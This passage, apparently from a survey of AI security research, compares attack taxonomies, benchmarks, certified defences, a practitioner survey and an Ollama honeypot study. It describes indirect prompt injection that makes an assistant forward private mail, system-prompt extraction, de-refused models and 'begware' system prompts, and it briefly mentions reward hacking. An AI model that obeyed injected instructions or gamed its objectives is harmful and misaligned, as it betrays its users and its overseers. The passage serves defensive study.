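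NIST recommends measuring accuracy, robustness and the other properties together. Suppose one defence gives 90% accuracy on ordinary inputs and 50% under attack, while another gives 85% and 60%. Neither is better overall, and reporting only accuracy under attack would hide the trade-off. Reporting both figures would still leave out privacy and fairness.

### Guarantees that state their own threat model

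A *certified defence* comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's answer. If the proof is correct, even an adaptive attack within that limit will fail, which gives supporters a good reply to the record of broken defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner left certified defences out of their 2018 study, so its findings aren't evidence against them.

*Randomised smoothing* is the version that NIST describes as working even for classifiers trained on large image collections. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and runs the classifier on each copy. The defended system gives the most common answer. If the classifier would give this answer to a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, then no change smaller than *R* in ℓ2 distance can alter the result:

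*R* = σ · *z*(*p*)

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 and *p* is 90%, *R* is about 0.64. If *p* is 99%, *R* rises to about 1.16, and if *p* is 50% or less, there is no guarantee. The defender estimates *p* from a sample of noisy copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

These distances are small. On the same scale, the change that made the iCub robot's vision system label a detergent bottle a cup measured about 0.98. Moving the striped picture described earlier one pixel to the side changed it by 100, though hardly anyone would notice. A certificate with a radius of 0.64 covers neither change. More noise would give a larger radius for the same *p*, but it would also make the pictures harder to classify.

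Smoothing usually certifies only some of the test images, and NIST says the number depends on the size of the permitted change, the data and the model. Formal verification proves robustness by analysing the network's calculations mathematically, without smoothing's random sampling. However, it requires a great deal of computation for large networks and supports only some kinds of calculation.

Certified defences also exist for poisoning. In *deep partition aggregation*, the defender splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and chooses the label with the most votes. Suppose there are 100 models, and 70 label a sign "stop" while 30 label it "speed limit". Each added example affects only one model, so it can change at most one vote. With 19 poisoned examples, "stop" still wins by at least 51 votes to 49. To withstand 250 poisoned examples, the correct label would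 need a lead of more than 500 votes, which requires training more than 500 models. Training that many may be feasible for small classifiers but is hardly feasible for large language models.

Of the classes of defence, "certified" best predicts what a defence stops, because the certificate specifies the limit of the protection. A smoothing certificate, for example, covers small ℓ2 changes to the input, but not poisoning, model theft or a sticker that changes a few pixels a lot. However, Gilmer and colleagues showed that real attackers seldom have to stay within a small distance of the original input.

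Language models lack even a convenient distance to certify, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. For agents, guarantees about actions are more promising. A separate program can enforce a fixed rule, such as never sending customer records outside the company, whatever text the model has read. But an attacker may still find a harmful action that the rules permit, forge the labels that record where information came from, or persuade the person who approves exceptions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing such programs against an attacker who knows the rules and tries all of these routes. In June 2026 it described their ability to withstand a strong attack of this kind as an open question.

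## Tests of the taxonomies against real and newly published attacks

A taxonomy's designers usually choose its examples, so the examples tend to fit. A harder test is to classify many attacks from other people's papers, or to check whether the classes describe what attackers do to real systems.

### Sorting the attacks in 932 papers

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, collected attacks on language models from 932 papers published between 2023 and the first half of 2026. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract every named attack on a finished model, leaving out poisoning and other attacks on training. This produced 6,366 mentions. Many were the same attack under different names, and merging them left 2,521. GCG, which uses gradients to search for text that jailbreaks a model, had the most names, with 29 across 376 papers.

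The team sorted these attacks into a detailed taxonomy of 507 entries and placed each entry in a grid, with rows for the attacker's goal and columns for the defence the attack gets round. For example, an attack belongs under "obfuscation" if it would fail against a model that could decode every disguise, and under "indirect injection" if it would fail against a model that could always identify text from an outsider. The table gives the number of entries in each cell.

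| | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images, sound or video | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful output** | 78 | 108 | 125 | 53 | *Empty* | 13 |
| **Hijacked tools and actions** | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 | *Empty* |
| **Extracted information** | 10 | 8 | 4 | *Empty* | *Empty* | 13 |
| **Disrupted service** | 13 | 2 | 1 | *Empty* | 4 | 7 |

Nineteen of the 24 cells contain at least one entry, but 74% of the entries are in the top row. These counts reflect what researchers study, and partly what Iyer and colleagues could think of, since 106 of the 507 entries are attacks that none of the papers mentioned. Researchers' interest is shifting as agents spread. Between late 2023 and early 2026, the top row's share of distinct attacks fell from 92% to 74%, while the share of attacks that hijack tools and actions rose from 5% to 16%.

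The team matched 2,360 of the 2,521 attacks to an entry in the grid and dropped the rest as out of scope or not really attacks. This coverage looks good, but they built the grid to cover this collection, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would fit later papers. Sixty entries are also catch-alls that hold ten or more attacks each, and the largest, for altered images, holds 126. The team also found that the collection contained only 8 of the 26 relevant attack papers in another survey's reference list, although other papers in the collection described the techniques in the missing 18.

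The empty cell for indirect prompt injection that extracts information is surprising, because a standard example of the technique is an injected email that makes an assistant forward private messages. Iyer and colleagues count an attack as hijacking if it succeeds by making the model act, and forwarding a message is an action. The cell is probably empty because of this rule, not because nobody has tried the attack.

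### What the benchmarks leave out

The team built the grid mainly to check benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models and defences. HarmBench, which tries 18 attack methods on chatbots, covers four cells in the top row. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test agents against indirect injection, and both cover hijacking and the extraction of information. Together, the three benchmarks cover 6 of the 24 cells, and three more that the team checked add none.

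Iyer and colleagues say that the three main benchmarks have "zero overlapping cells", but their own mapping puts InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells. One is the cell for extracting information by indirect injection, which their grid of attacks leaves empty. InjecAgent has 32 data-stealing goals, so the attack exists. The team seems to have applied its rule about actions when it sorted attacks but not when it mapped benchmarks. The benchmarks cover five of the 19 cells that contain attacks.

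The benchmarks cover about 80% of entries but only 25% of cells, because they test the attacks that researchers study most. Iyer and colleagues prefer the figure for cells, since the number of entries in a cell measures attention and not danger. Their objection to counting entries is fair, but counting cells doesn't measure danger either, because it gives a cell with one entry the same weight as a cell with 125.

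The gap in the bottom row doesn't depend on the counting method. None of the six benchmarks tests an attack on availability, because they all score what the model writes, and an attack that slows a model down can leave its answers correct. One published attack made models produce up to 46 times as many tokens without making their answers wrong. Another cut a service to 1% of its capacity with five requests a minute. Researchers have filled the cell that Biggio and Roli left blank, but testing a defence only on these benchmarks still won't include any attack of this kind.

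### Do two people put an attack in the same cell?

Chu worked alone, but Iyer and colleagues checked whether two experts would classify the attacks the same way. The experts independently classified 115 attacks, choosing the same cell for 86.1% of them and the same entry, out of 507, for 70.4%.

Some of this agreement could be luck. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

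A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For the cells, κ was a high 0.84, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 13% of the attacks.

The average combines kinds of attack on which agreement differed widely, though. The experts chose different cells for 6 of the 15 attacks that disclose information and 4 of the 15 that disrupt service, but for only 6 of the other 85. People evidently find jailbreaks easy to recognise and attacks on confidentiality or availability much harder to place. This is not very surprising, because the term "availability" has caused trouble since 2006.

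The experts also seem to have reviewed Gemini's answers rather than classified the attacks from scratch, which probably raised their agreement. One expert accepted 92% of Gemini's classifications and the other 72%. When the team had a second language model, Claude Opus 4.6, classify 200 attacks, it chose the same row as Gemini for 94.5% and the same cell for 80.5%. Most disagreements about the cell were therefore over which defence an attack gets round rather than what the attacker wants.

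### Blurred logos and other cheap tricks

An attack can appear in hundreds of papers without anyone using it outside a laboratory. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that real attackers mostly use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm caused by AI systems, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples.

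The researchers then obtained data from a security company whose detector uses deep learning to spot phishing pages, which imitate a well-known site to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages and sent them to human experts. Most were unlike anything in its training data. Among the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been around for decades. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces case studies from a catalogue of attacks, lists how often each logo trick appeared. The most common were changing the style of the company's name (25), blurring the logo (23) and cropping it (20). The counts total 147, but the researchers published 100 such pages, so some pages presumably combined several tricks.

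The company's detector was also only one part of a larger system. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as another example. It has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods, and the first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries. Few messages reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The verdict combines several layers and comes after a delay, so a spammer can't easily tell what went wrong. Biggio and Roli's θ, which lists what an attacker knows about one classifier, would describe only a small part of this system.

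Research papers usually measure an attacker's effort in queries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on what they already knew about phishing. An attacker who is short of time might well prefer the third-place team's approach. Apruzzese and colleagues went through 1,549 papers from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

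The title of their paper makes a stronger claim than their evidence supports, and they admit in their slides that they cannot prove it yet. A victim who finds an altered image or file usually can't tell whether the attacker used a gradient to make it. Successful attackers also have little reason to report their attacks to a database.

### How much access do outsiders have?

Whether an attack is practical depends partly on what access companies give outsiders. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who build AI systems about one project each. The table compares the access that some common attacks need with how many respondents gave it to outsiders.

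| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Respondents who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Submit inputs and see the outputs | 35.3% |
| Black-box evasion | Submit inputs, without having the model | 34.6% |
| White-box evasion | Submit inputs and have the model | 4.1% |
| Poisoning | The training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | The training data, and submit inputs later | 4.7% |

Every attack was therefore possible somewhere, but the white-box access that so many papers assume was rare. The figures for poisoning are probably too low, because an attacker can also tamper with data before a company collects it. Among respondents who kept outsiders away from their training data, at least 42% took some of it from public sources. Nearly half of all respondents also fine-tuned models that someone else had trained, which gives an attacker another route of attack.

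Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume an unrealistically capable attacker. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier survey, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the data, but fewer than 11% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources. This criticism still applies to poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance, but much less to backdoors in language models, since Souly and colleagues later planted one with 250 documents, a tiny fraction of the data.

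The mismatch in queries is also smaller than it first appears, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows more. The attacks in eight of 11 papers on black-box evasion needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents set their limit in that range, but about 24% allowed more than 1,000, including 15.5% who set no limit.

The survey ran from April to July 2023 and excluded people who only used products such as ChatGPT, so it doesn't cover agents that read web pages written by strangers. Respondents also described the access they meant to give, which is less than an attacker gets by stealing a password.

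### Eighty-four days of uninvited visitors

A honeypot shows what attackers do without relying on company reports. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) put four fake servers on the internet from 29 June to 20 September 2026. Each imitated Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computers, and required no password. None had a language model behind it; two gave fixed replies, and two could also answer simple questions and remember what a visitor had done.

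They received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses.

| What visitors did | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Asked which models or software version the server had | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| Sent inputs to a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| Tried to download, create, upload or delete models | 3,983 | 1.4% |

Most of the inputs were trivial, such as a multiplication or a request to repeat a word. Visitors were probably checking whether the server worked and which model it was running. Some of the traffic came from harmless services that map the internet.

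A small part of the traffic was clearly hostile. Visitors tried to read passwords and keys from the server, install software that mines cryptocurrency, and get the model to reveal its instructions or earlier conversations. They also made 501 requests to download models already modified not to refuse requests. Only 19 prompts asked for harmful content, such as a drug recipe, whereas jailbreaks dominate the research literature.

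Elzer and colleagues found examples of all five classes in a recent taxonomy of attacks on agents by Tamuka and colleagues, but those classes may still cover only a small share of the requests. Prompts that sought information about the model or its system (4,148), earlier messages (138) or harmful content (19) total 4,305, or about 1.5% of all requests. This figure is rough because it includes innocent-looking questions about which model was running and omits attempts to exhaust the server or misuse tools, for which the study gives no totals. Counting requests also gives a lot of weight to persistent visitors, since one address sent 63,690 requests to a single server.

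Much of the remaining hostile traffic exploited ordinary software flaws, which NIST leaves out on purpose. Two other cases are harder to excuse.

Some visitors may only have wanted to use somebody else's model for free. This costs the owner money, but it doesn't fool, corrupt or copy the model. It isn't misuse in NIST's sense either, because an open server has no technical restriction to bypass. It might count as an availability attack if it slowed the service for others.

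In the other case, visitors tried to create models with instructions to tell users that their system had been hacked and ask for a donation in bitcoin. The researchers call this "begware". The attacker writes the system prompt in the owner's place, rather than acting as a user or a third party whose text the model reads. This isn't poisoning in the usual sense. NIST's "model control" is perhaps the closest match, though it mainly covers changing a model's parameters.

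The honeypot could attract only some kinds of attacker. It had no real model to steal and no documents or users, so it could hardly have recorded indirect prompt injection or an attempt to evade a detector. Its results describe people who look for unprotected servers, and may be of little use for understanding attackers who target a particular company.

### Catalogues for practitioners

Security teams often use catalogues that grew out of ordinary computer security. The best known is ATLAS, from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. ATLAS divides an attack into *tactics*, the attacker's intermediate aims, and *techniques*, the ways of achieving them. The 2026 version that Elzer and colleagues used has 16 tactics, from reconnaissance and gaining access, through staying in the system and stealing credentials, to the final impact. The honeypot recorded 14 of them, and its design made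 the other two, gaining extra privileges and moving to other machines, nearly impossible.

ATLAS also collects case studies, and the phishing pages are one of them.

| Step | ATLAS tactic | What happened, or could happen next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI attack staging | Someone altered a company's logo by hand |
| 2 | Defence evasion | The model that compares images missed the imitation, but other parts of the detector caught it |
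| 3 | Initial access | A page that got through could collect a victim's password |
| 4 | Impact | The victim could lose money or private information |

Biggio and Roli would describe the same attacker by properties: an integrity violation at test time, little knowledge of the model, and freedom to change anything as long as people still trust the page. That description would be the same whether or not the other parts of the detector caught the page. The sequence shows where the attack stopped, so the company can see which part of its system blocked it. However, the sequence doesn't record what the attacker knew, so the company can't use it to judge whether keeping its model secret would help. Names also change between versions, and the first tactic in the table appears to be the one that Elzer and colleagues call "AI attack adaptation".

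OWASP, which publishes free guidance on software security, takes a simpler approach and ranks risks. The 2026 edition of its Top 10 for language models includes prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving a model more power to act than it needs. The honeypot recorded attempts at nine of the ten. A separate OWASP list for agents, first published in December 2025, covers risks such as hijacked goals and misused tools. These lists mix attacks with design mistakes such as excessive agency. This makes them more useful to developers, who can fix those mistakes, but less suitable for classifying incidents.

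Nagaraja and Bahsi needed more than either catalogue to study their healthcare assistant. They combined ATLAS with the OWASP list and added ordinary computer threats, because a list of separate threats doesn't show how an attacker gets from one to the next.

Microsoft's 2019 list of machine learning failures instead divides them by whether anyone caused them deliberately. Intentional failures include poisoning, model theft and adversarial examples. Unintentional ones include reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, and poor performance in conditions unlike those in training. A 2025 successor for agents separates security failures from safety failures. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face would fit among the unintentional failures. The division between intentional and unintentional failures is hard to apply because a defender often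 doesn't know the cause. A phishing page that confuses a detector could be a deliberate evasion or an unusual page, and the 9,000 pages in the company's queue probably included both.

Classification also has legal consequences. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to address, where appropriate, data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks, and "model flaws". The first four correspond closely to classes in the research taxonomies, but a flaw is a weakness rather than an attack. Prompt injection isn't named, though it could count as an input designed to make the model err. Attacks that only slow a system down aren't named either, but they are probably covered by the article's more general duty to resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. That duty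 fits prompt injection through a stranger's document better than it fits jailbreaking, because someone who jailbreaks a chatbot is often an authorised user.

### Worst cases and common cases

Researchers criticised for studying attacks nobody uses can reasonably reply that they want to know what attackers could do, rather than what they usually do. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. If attackers now use simple tricks because they work, blocking those tricks may push attackers towards better methods.

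In this view, the gradient is mainly a quick way to find weaknesses. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could follow much the same procedure by trying random changes and keeping the best. This would take longer but exploit the same weakness, so a detector that fails against gradient-based attacks has a problem even if no criminal ever computes a gradient.

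Some sceptics overstate their case too. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, states that a real attacker doesn't have white-box access to a deployed model. That may be true of most intrusion detectors, but it is false for the 4.1% of systems in the 2023 survey that outsiders could attack with full access to the model. Many companies also start from a public model that an attacker can download.

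The reply works best as a defence of generous assumptions about an attacker's knowledge. It works less well for assumptions about the changes an attacker may make, as Gilmer and colleagues had argued. The phishers could crop the logo or leave it out, so a detector could do well in the usual white-box test and still miss their pages. The audit found a similar problem with goals. Benchmarks that cover only harmful or hijacked behaviour don't test the worst case for a company that most fears a huge bill.

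A defender also can't decide what to do first from the worst case alone. A company that left an Ollama server open in the summer of 2026 would have gained far more from a password than from a better defence against jailbreaks. To choose between less obvious measures, it would need to know how often each attack happens and what it costs the attacker and the defender. The honeypot recorded how often attacks happened to one kind of target over 84 days. The incident database, the practitioner survey and the 932 papers contain no comparable figures for attacks on a company's private systems.
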